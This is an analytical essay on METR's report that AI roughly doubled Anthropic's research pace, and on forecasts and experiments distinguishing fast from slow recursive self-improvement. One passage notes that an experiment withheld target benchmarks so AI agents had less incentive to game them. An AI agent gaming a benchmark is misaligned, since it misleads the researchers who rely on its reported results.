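METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and writes in the public version that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

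Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but it also means that the redactions most affect the evidence about what caused the acceleration, which is the evidence outsiders most need.

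### What each estimate covers

METR published several estimates, and their ranges describe different kinds of uncertainty.

| Estimate | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | Uncertainty about which models and which formula to use |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other modelling choices | How likely each value is |
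| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers | Differences in how closely companies tune models to benchmarks |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3 wouldn't surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks | Less clearly defined work |
| About 80% | METR's guess at AI's share of the acceleration in October 2026 | AI's share earlier in the year |

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval allows only for error in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 shortly before, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

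Brinsa explains that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so more data of the same kind may not show which is right. Rodriguez writes that almost every version of METR's analysis gave a figure of around two. If so, results near 1.1 or 2.9 are unusual, but the 95% interval still makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

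METR's overall judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as the benchmark scores. It isn't a statistical estimate, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. One reason to take it seriously is that METR had expected something else. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, gives METR's reasons why a large acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. Evaluators who change their minds are less likely to have found what they were looking for, but they may still have misread the evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

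### How much did AI contribute?

The 80% figure is easy to misread. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, not 2. The true factor could be higher if AI was already helping during the baseline period.

The public evidence for the figure comes mainly from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. Others described early signs of AI contributing on its own to several parts of model training, but METR found that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts. According to Anthropic's own data, which Rodriguez cites, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish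 early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

These accounts make it believable that AI sped up research, but they don't establish by how much, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) points out that one researcher whom METR quotes favoured a different explanation. Anthropic redacted it, leaving only the words "redacted non-AI factor".

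Rodriguez also cites the timing as evidence. The acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But a new model can't affect the scores of models that are already finished. dprkay expects a fairly long delay while researchers learn to use the new tools, make discoveries with them and train another model. If the faster trend began as soon as the better tools arrived, something else probably started it. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

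Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, also suggests that AI's contribution was small at first. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the company as saying that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. If METR's guess is right, AI went from a minor cause of the acceleration to the dominant one in well under a year. That is possible, since the models improved a lot over those months and METR found that AI's share was growing. But the public report doesn't contain enough evidence to trace the change.

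### Did one large model produce the gain?

Rodriguez describes another interpretation of the benchmark scores, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about 23 months of progress in 12. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates more than eight months of progress in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. If we treat the six extra months as a one-off gain, 17 months of progress remain, or 1.4 times the old pace. If we use Todd's lower estimate of six months instead of eight, the result is about 1.6.

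Whether to remove the jump depends on how later models improved. If Mythos Preview had brought only a one-time gain, later models would have improved at the old pace from a higher starting point. METR judged that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. dprkay tried several other fits to METR's chart and found that a jump plus a faster trend matched the scores quite well. The trend after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview.

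Another of dprkay's fits counts against Ord's interpretation. Leaving out the Mythos models made the recent trend steeper, at about 35 index points a year instead of 29. However, Anthropic may have improved its smaller models by training them on Mythos outputs, in which case their rapid progress could also be temporary. The chart may also contain fewer independent results than it seems to. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score within 2 points of them, so dprkay suspects they are versions of the same models.

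METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This seems to answer Ord, because a model whose training compute was on the usual trend shouldn't get an unusual boost from its size. But dprkay notes that the statement might only mean that compute didn't double faster than before over the whole period. Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run trend while the compute used for some of the models around it fell well below it. Progress would then look uneven, and the estimated slope would depend on the order in which the models came. We would need to know each model's training compute to tell whether this happened.

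The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied differently to Ord, pointing out that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR also says that the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. This defends METR's judgement well, since criticising only the weaker half of an argument doesn't refute it. But outsiders still can't decide between 1.4 and 1.9 for themselves.

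### Was Anthropic unusually slow before?

The other estimate of 1.4, from METR's analysis of all developers, is unrelated to model size. Rodriguez reports two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or it may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less than they did.

If Anthropic was catching up, METR's baseline was too slow. A baseline 25% below the company's normal pace would turn a true acceleration of 1.4 into a measured one of 1.9. METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. One possible cause is that Anthropic adopted reasoning models later than its competitors. Epoch AI found that the whole industry sped up with those models in 2024, so in that case some of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 would be a gain its competitors had already made.

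thezvi argued in April that comparing Claude with earlier versions of Claude was still the right test. If Claude models had always done worse on the index than their usefulness suggested, a new Claude model would have the same weakness, so a sudden rise would be informative. That is reasonable if the weakness stayed constant. But it might not have, since a company can start paying more attention to benchmarks at any time.

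Each objection alone lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.4. If the two were independent, applying both would lower it to about 1.0, which would mean no acceleration. But they probably overlap, because Mythos Preview took Anthropic from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index, according to an analysis that thezvi discusses. Removing the jump therefore also removes much of the catching up. An estimate somewhat below 1.9 seems fair on the public scores alone, but the objections don't justify rejecting the acceleration entirely.

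Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who simulated the feedback loop, tried to test the result using public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. Tadepalli didn't have to rely on Anthropic's internal scores, so his test is useful evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up. But public data can't establish how much of the speedup was due to AI.

### Staff and spending

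Hiring is one of the few alternative causes in the public report. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers. One called hiring probably the biggest factor, and another called it one of the two biggest.

Hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or hired unusually good people, because steady hiring was already contributing to the old pace. Suppose Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its earlier trend implied. Under Cotra's assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of labour, efficiency would grow about 1.4 times as fast. If efficiency used to account for two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Hiring on that scale could therefore explain more than the 20% that METR's guess leaves for all causes other than AI, but far less than the whole acceleration.

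METR had data on staff numbers, so it was well placed to test this. According to Rodriguez, METR's view was that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. That argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because extra staff can raise the pace for as long as the company keeps them.

Spending on chips is harder to separate from AI's contribution. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, mentions sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They objected that the public report lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that investment in compute was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. Ball adds that METR ruled out only training compute, whereas the leading companies have also enormously increased the compute they use to run AI models.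 Anthropic needs that compute to write software, design experiments and produce training data.

For example, suppose Anthropic bought ten times as many chips for its AI agents without improving the agents. The agents could do ten times the work, and METR would be right to say that the company's use of AI had sped up its research. But the speedup would come from spending, and progress would stop speeding up when the spending stopped growing, unless the extra research also produced agents that were better or cheaper to run. METR saw records of spending on agents, but the public version of its report doesn't show how much of the 80% came from better models and how much came from running more agents.

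METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of important limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. But its understanding changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The finding also depends on Anthropic's access to chips developing roughly as planned, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing, which is the case in which the fast and slow hypotheses differ.

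### Anthropic's own threshold

The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Before crossing it, the company plans to monitor its internal AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes parts of a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

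The public statement was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but it gave readers little idea of how close that was to the threshold of 2. No available method can distinguish the two figures. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was as wide as METR's 95% interval for the benchmark trend, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

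In its separate review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, even though it thought the models might have crossed the threshold. METR had already said in its May review of an earlier risk report that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Part of the difficulty is that people describe the threshold in two ways. The policy compares Anthropic's current pace with its earlier one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast Anthropic's research would be moving without AI. METR's central estimates give a ratio of about 2 for the first comparison and about 1.7 for the second. The policy's wording also requires a company to double its fastest sustained pace, not its average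 pace during a weak period.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. A few days before METR published its report, the company amended the documents for its stock market listing. Hyperdimensional quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company was still evaluating the implications.

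This admission is some evidence for METR's conclusion, because crossing the threshold creates obligations Anthropic would otherwise avoid. But a company selling shares may benefit from appearing to improve quickly, and Anthropic relied on much of the same internal data as METR. On the day METR published, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis and where the company stood relative to the threshold.

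### How well validated is the estimate?

Validating an estimate first requires a measure with known error, and a capability index isn't one. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the problem is worst for the newest models, which affect the estimate most. Its tests of other modelling choices usefully exposed some of this uncertainty but couldn't remove it.

Real-world results could help calibrate AECI. METR thinks the index might exaggerate progress by concentrating on tasks that are easy to check, but also that it has sometimes understated growth in what models can do outside tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmarks with agents' everyday work but made little use of Anthropic data, because the company had released less detail than OpenAI and Google. Outsiders therefore can't make that comparison for Anthropic.

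METR did somewhat better on the counterfactual. Its access to company records let it rule out faster growth in training compute, which outsiders couldn't have done with much confidence. For the remaining causes, it had to imagine how Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Neither METR nor the company's researchers had a control group. The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess, and it could be far off without contradicting any of the public evidence.

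Agreement between the methods is also hard to assess. METR considered several kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency and interviews, which could easily have disagreed. But nearly all of the evidence came from one company, and the redactions hide how closely the different kinds agreed. METR put little weight on the informal staff polls. Tadepalli's analysis is more independent, but it tests only the pace of progress.

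METR's result has passed one modest test. If Mythos Preview had brought only a one-off gain, the models after it should have returned to the old pace, and so far they don't seem to have. However, METR already had those models' scores when it chose its analysis, and dprkay's version, with a jump and a smaller acceleration, also fits them. Anthropic's forecasts for a future model would have allowed a much better test, but Anthropic showed them to METR without letting it publish them.

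## Would fast and slow self-improvement look different early on?

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI, the next few years could bring anything from superintelligence to a speed-up that fades. Researchers have published forecasts of both. Early data can show which is right only if the fast and slow forecasts differ visibly within a year or two.

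### Four forecasts

Cotra made the most dramatic forecast, in November 2026. If AI lets Anthropic's researchers do a year's work in about a month, better models should soon let them work even faster, which would bring the next models sooner. A naive extrapolation of that process reaches superintelligence within a year.

This is worth taking seriously partly because well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt considers a rapid software-driven explosion likely, yet thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish writes that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default.

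For progress to compound, labour uplift has to grow faster than research gets harder. Anthropic's staff reported that their gain had doubled in a few months, from sixfold to 12-fold. If true uplift doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold in six. Under Cotra's assumptions about labour and compute, keeping up a doubled pace of progress for six months requires uplift to grow 2.3-fold if returns to research (r) are 2, and 5.2-fold if r is 1. So progress would keep speeding up in the first case and slow down in the second.

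Davidson and Houlden of Forethought published their forecast in August 2025. It starts later, when AI can do all of the research at a company that gets no new chips. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and that each system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast. They give about a 60% chance that the following year would bring more than three years of progress at recent rates, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years.

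Their simulations draw on three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up of software progress (2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8), r (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). The initial speed-up largely determines the results. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year through software alone would require software to improve six times as fast. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The full simulations give 57% and 18%. Simulations in which the feedback loop accelerates roughly cancel out those in which it fades, so the forecast is mostly a guess about the initial speed-up and doesn't favour either hypothesis much. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope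 calculation.

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current feedback gain of 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but does not expect a sudden explosion soon. His best evidence is OpenAI's records, which show that its agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

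Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* adds that OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments per researcher would take about 1,200 times the tokens. But experiments need chips, so a chip shortage would limit the number of experiments even if AI were making each one much more useful.

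Naam also argues that adding agents brings roughly logarithmic returns on hard problems, or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100. Such returns can't sustain a loop in which each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling the labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Experiments support Naam's claim, though he concedes that they are few and that the returns may change.

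Naam's estimate does not fit easily with METR's. With a gain of 0.2, each improvement leads to another 0.2 times as large, then one 0.04 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, the loop could therefore raise the pace of progress by only about a quarter in the long run. METR's guess about AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Maintaining that would take a gain of about 0.4. If Naam is right, either METR overestimated AI's contribution or much of the speed-up will fade. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he also argued in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's report has since weakened that argument.

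*Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues from how companies build models that AI is improving itself but that the process loses a lot along the way. Agents are good at optimising a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents, but few people could think of useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. People still decide which projects get the chips. Lambert expects a few years of progress that will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

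Lambert's objections are strongest while people supervise the work. In a reply to Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), Greenblatt pointed out that forecasts of very large speed-ups assume AI that beats people at research as a whole, including the messy parts. Lambert predicted in that essay that there would not be "an obvious acceleration", which looks doubtful now, and that it would take years to know for sure, which has held up well.

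### What shapes can a loop produce?

A one-off jump happens when a company makes a gain it can't repeat, such as removing waste from the code that runs its chips. Its models get better, then go back to improving at the old rate. If AI tools make research permanently faster but each improvement only just offsets the extra difficulty of the next, progress settles at a higher steady rate. If each improvement more than offsets that difficulty, the rate keeps rising. In the most extreme case, the rate rises so quickly that capability would, in theory, become infinite on a particular date.

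As with acceleration factors, the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. Lambert's phrase "more linear than exponential" is therefore ambiguous, because linear growth on a capability index could correspond to exponential growth in effective compute.

When AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips, the growth model used to estimate r takes this form, where A is efficiency:

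rate of change of A = k × A^s

Here k and s are constants, and s is above 1 whenever r is. In this equation, all growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If the rate of change is A × log A instead, the growth rate still rises forever, but A is finite on every date.

The equation also treats each improvement as feeding back instantly. In reality, someone has to design, train and test the better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. A finite number of rounds can only produce a finite capability, however large each improvement is. For capability to become infinite by some date, there would have to be infinitely many rounds before then, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly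 towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling halved the time needed for the next, successive doublings might take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so the possible improvements soon run out.

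Suppose two companies each take 12 months to produce their first generation, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, except that the second company has a minimum generation time of three months.

| Generation | Finished at month, no minimum | Finished at month, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 27 |
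| 6 | 23.6 | 30 |

If every generation doubles efficiency, the two companies' records are identical for the first 21 months. The first company's efficiency then becomes infinite at month 24, while the second company's keeps doubling four times a year.

Ord suggests that a real explosion might have four phases: exponential growth at the speed of human research, a period in which the growth rate rises as generation times fall, exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau. The fast hypothesis would describe the second phase well and the third badly. But a company in the third phase might still be improving its models very quickly. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

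### Three curves through the same year

Suppose a company's capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and has risen by 30 in the last 12 months. At least three histories fit that total:

- The index jumped by 15 points at some time during the year and otherwise rose at the old rate.
- The rate doubled to 30 points a year at the start and stayed there.
- The rate climbed evenly from 15 points a year at the start to 45 at the end, averaging 30.

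If each pattern continues without another jump, the total gains are as follows.

| Month | One-off jump | Steady doubled rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 14 | 32.5 | 35 | 37.9 |
| 18 | 37.5 | 45 | 56.3 |
| 24 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

Growth without limit can also fit. If the rate again started at 15 but was inversely proportional to the time left before a final date, the index would gain 30 points in 12 months and become infinite shortly after month 15.

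Scores from within the first year don't help much. The steady rate and the rising rate are furthest apart that year at month 6, when the steady rate gives 15 points and the rising rate gives 11.3. These scores could reveal a sudden jump, but only if the company finished models shortly before and after it.

By month 18, the steady-rate prediction is 7.5 points from the jump prediction and 11.3 points from the rising-rate prediction. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, counting both test error and chance differences between models, the gain from one model to another has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If we then picked whichever curve was closer to the measured gain, we would confuse the jump with the steady rate about 19% of the time, and the steady rate with the rising one about 9% of the time.

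More models would reduce the error, but a company doesn't finish many in six months. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A model finished at month 14 would barely help, because the curves have hardly separated by then. Closely related models may also share errors.

One unusual model could also mislead us. By Todd's estimate, Claude Mythos Preview brought about six months' progress in two months. Even at the old rate, those four extra months of progress would add 5 points here, two-thirds of the gap between the jump and the steady rate at month 18. We could easily mistake a second jump of that size for a lasting acceleration.

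The starting estimate is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration factor runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which in this example means 22.5 to 42 points a year. A steady rate within that range could produce a gain of 34 to 63 points by month 18, so it could match any of the three predictions.

By month 24, the gaps are 15 and 30 points, large enough to tell these particular curves apart with decent data. But actual progress may not follow any of them exactly. A 7.5-point jump combined with a rate that climbs from 15 to 30 points a year over the first 12 months also produces a total gain of 30 points by month 12. If the rate keeps climbing at the same speed, the total reaches 47 points at month 18, only 2 more than the steady doubled rate predicts, and 67.5 at month 24. A loop that keeps accelerating could therefore look like a steady one for most of the second year.

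### What a clear early result would leave open

If the index does rise by 90 points in two years, that would be good evidence against a one-off jump, but the slow hypothesis also allows the rate to rise while AI tools spread through a company. Ord goes further and argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because later growth can always offset earlier growth. In his example, a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. An economist using the standard equation would infer that it was heading for infinity, but the same numbers also fit a curve that always stays finite.

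A weak result wouldn't rule out a strong feedback loop either. In Burtsev's model, an improvement takes time to produce a better research tool, and this delay limits how quickly anyone would notice a feedback gain above one. However much research a company does, the effect of an extra improvement can't grow at a rate faster than ln(gain) divided by the delay. The table shows that effect's shortest possible doubling time.

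| Feedback gain | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 44 months | 7 months |
| 1.3 | 16 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 month |

Burtsev considers six months a plausible delay. With that delay, a loop with a gain of 1.3 would need well over a year to double the effect of any single improvement. New chips, staff and training data would also be changing the index during that time. If AI cut the delay to a month, the same gain would show up within about three months. Falling generation times might therefore be an earlier warning than rising scores, and Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

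Later bottlenecks are the harder problem, because the work that AI speeds up first is unlikely to be typical. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that programming is the easiest stage to automate, since computers can check code and AI companies are full of expert programmers. A company could therefore progress quickly for two years and then stall on skills for which it has neither automatic checks nor good data. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, training compute, experiments and the computing power to run AI. It also notes that AI might get better at research and development without improving as much at other things.

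Burtsev's model allows for this. As a line of research runs out, the gain falls back below one, and a breakthrough can push it up again, so progress might come in several bursts. In one of the paper's scenarios, the gain rises only a little above one and drops back well before AI reaches human level, yet AI still gets there after 13 years instead of 24. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but the scenario shows that a loop can greatly speed up progress even if it fades.

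An early bottleneck can also disappear. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2026. He thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same thing to happen there. Proofs are much easier to check than AI research, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that agents that choose research projects badly today will still do so in two years.

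### What would embarrass each side?

Cotra's extrapolation is the easiest to test because its date is so close. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, while its researchers get far more help from AI than they do now, progress isn't compounding as the extrapolation requires. However, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support. If the companies do slow down, their models could follow the curve that the slow hypothesis predicts even if the fast one is true.

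If a company automated all of its research and its software then improved less than twice as fast as before, the result would fall outside the range Davidson and Houlden considered, and they would have to explain it. But their forecast applies only after full automation, so three uneventful years without it wouldn't count against them.

Naam's estimate of a feedback gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would be very hard to defend if Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for another two years while its staff and chips grew only at their old rates. He would also have to reconsider if the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew from about 15 minutes to several days. He has said his conclusion should change as the data change.

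Lambert doubts that AI will find the next major change in method, comparable to reasoning models, so an AI system that did so with little human guidance would be strong evidence against his view. In his 2025 essay, he also suggests watching how companies use their chips. If AI research sped up further research, he argued, companies would all want to give it more computing power, so a falling share for research relative to serving customers would support his view. This sign is useful because companies would be risking their own money, but it mainly shows what their managers believe, and a company might spend more on research just to keep up with a competitor.

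The cost of progress may be more informative than its speed, because a company can keep improving its AI for years by spending more. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending. If the cost of each further doubling of efficiency fell several times in a row, including the cost of the computing power used by AI agents, that would count against the slow hypothesis. If the cost kept rising as fast as before while AI took over most of the work, that would count against the fast hypothesis.

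More famous proofs by AI wouldn't contradict anyone's predictions. Naam already expects AI to be superhuman at mathematics and parts of programming, and Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

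## Which experiments could tell fast from slow self-improvement?

Researchers can't tell from past data how much of AI's progress came from staff, chips or better AI tools, because companies increased all three together. In an experiment, they can change one and hold the others fixed. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could by applying theory and statistics to the existing data, and that experiments were now the best way to make progress. Several designs are feasible in the next few years, and each tests a different part of the feedback loop.

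### The same problem for successive models

In the most direct test, researchers ask several generations of a company's models to reduce the compute that a program for training a small language model needs to reach a given level of performance. Each generation gets the same starting program, the same chips for experiments and the same budget for its own computation. Researchers then run the improved programs using data and model sizes that were withheld from the models being tested. They record the log gain, the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency rose. Halving the compute needed is a log gain of 0.69.

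Larger gains from newer models would show that they are better researchers. Self-improvement could still slow down, because at a real company each generation starts from methods that the last one has already improved, so the easy ideas are gone. Sunehag therefore defines a system as showing positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves a bigger one on the same budget. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system it started from, because a fixed target can get easier to reach while further improvement gets harder.

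The experiment therefore needs a condition in which the newer model starts from the program the older model improved. The log gains in this table are invented.

| Model | Starting program | Log gain if the loop is weakening | Log gain if the loop is strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Newer | Original | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Newer | Improved by the older model | 0.40 | 0.60 |

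The newer model is the better researcher in both columns. In the weakening loop, it gets less out of the improved program than the older model got out of the original, so progress with fixed chips would slow, while in the strengthening loop it gets more. The fast hypothesis predicts the strengthening pattern for several generations in a row, and the slow hypothesis predicts that the pattern soon stops.

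*RSI Arena* (2026) used parts of this design. AI agents trained the same base model of about 30 billion parameters under matched budgets, choosing their own data and methods. Their instructions named no target benchmark, which reduced the incentive to game one, and people compared the finished models without knowing which agent had trained them. Testing the feedback loop would require successive generations of agents, each starting where the last one finished.

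*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets useful rules for such tests. A single run must produce several improvements, because one could be luck. Every version must get the same evaluation budget, so that a gain can't come from extra computation. The gains must also hold on tasks that weren't used to select the winning versions, and the final agent must compete with a strong human-built agent.

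The results could still mislead. A newer model's training data may include methods published after the older one finished training, so it could do better by recalling them. Giving every model the same library of papers would reduce this advantage. "The same budget" is also ambiguous, since newer models may cost more per word. METR's expenditure horizon, as described by The Decoder, suggests setting the budget in dollars and counting people's work, experiments and the cost of running the AI. Finally, the problem must leave room for improvement. The program in METR's NanoGPT test would be a poor choice, because the best agents improved it by only about 1% to 1.5%.

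### How many runs would it take?

Two runs of the same model can give quite different results, so researchers need enough of them to average out luck. The usual rule for comparing two groups is:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of runs per group, σ is the standard deviation of log gain between runs (not the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol), and δ is the difference that researchers want to detect. With the factor of 16, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

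Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 and the difference is 0.1, meaning one generation improves efficiency about 10% more than another. Then n = 16 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 144 runs per generation.

| Difference in log gain | Runs per generation, standard deviation 0.3 | Runs per generation, standard deviation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 576 |
| 0.05 | 576 | 2,304 |

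The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, so researchers should first measure it in a small pilot. Testing four generations, each starting from its predecessor's program, would take 576 runs at 144 per generation. Even that is barely enough to test for a sustained speed-up, because if each of the three comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the chance of detecting all three is only about 50%.

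All 576 runs would cost about $4.3 million, which is modest for a large company. OpenAI spent over 200 times as much on research compute in 2024. According to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one of Nvidia's B200 chips, which comes to $225 at an assumed price of $5 an hour. If each agent trains 20 such models to test its ideas, its experiments cost $4,500. Allowing another $3,000 for running the agent itself, as Kirgis and colleagues did for each of their research questions, brings the total to $7,500 per run.

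Nobody could afford hundreds of runs at the size of a leading model, so the experiment depends on small-scale gains carrying over to larger models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* warns that a change that helps one model and training setup may not help another. Researchers could check by picking 20 improved programs at random from each generation and running each with 100 times the compute, at a cost of about $450,000 per generation. The small-scale result would exaggerate the strength of the loop if newer models' advantage shrank as the runs got larger, and understate it if the advantage grew. Even these runs would be far smaller than a leading company's main training run, and Ho and Whitfill point out that only someone with enough compute for a run that large can test methods at that scale.

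### Holding back the newest model

The generation experiment leaves out human researchers. To include them, a company could give its newest model to a random half of its teams for two or three months while the other half keeps the previous model. Both groups would have the same number of chips per person, and the company would compare how much each group's research improved its methods.

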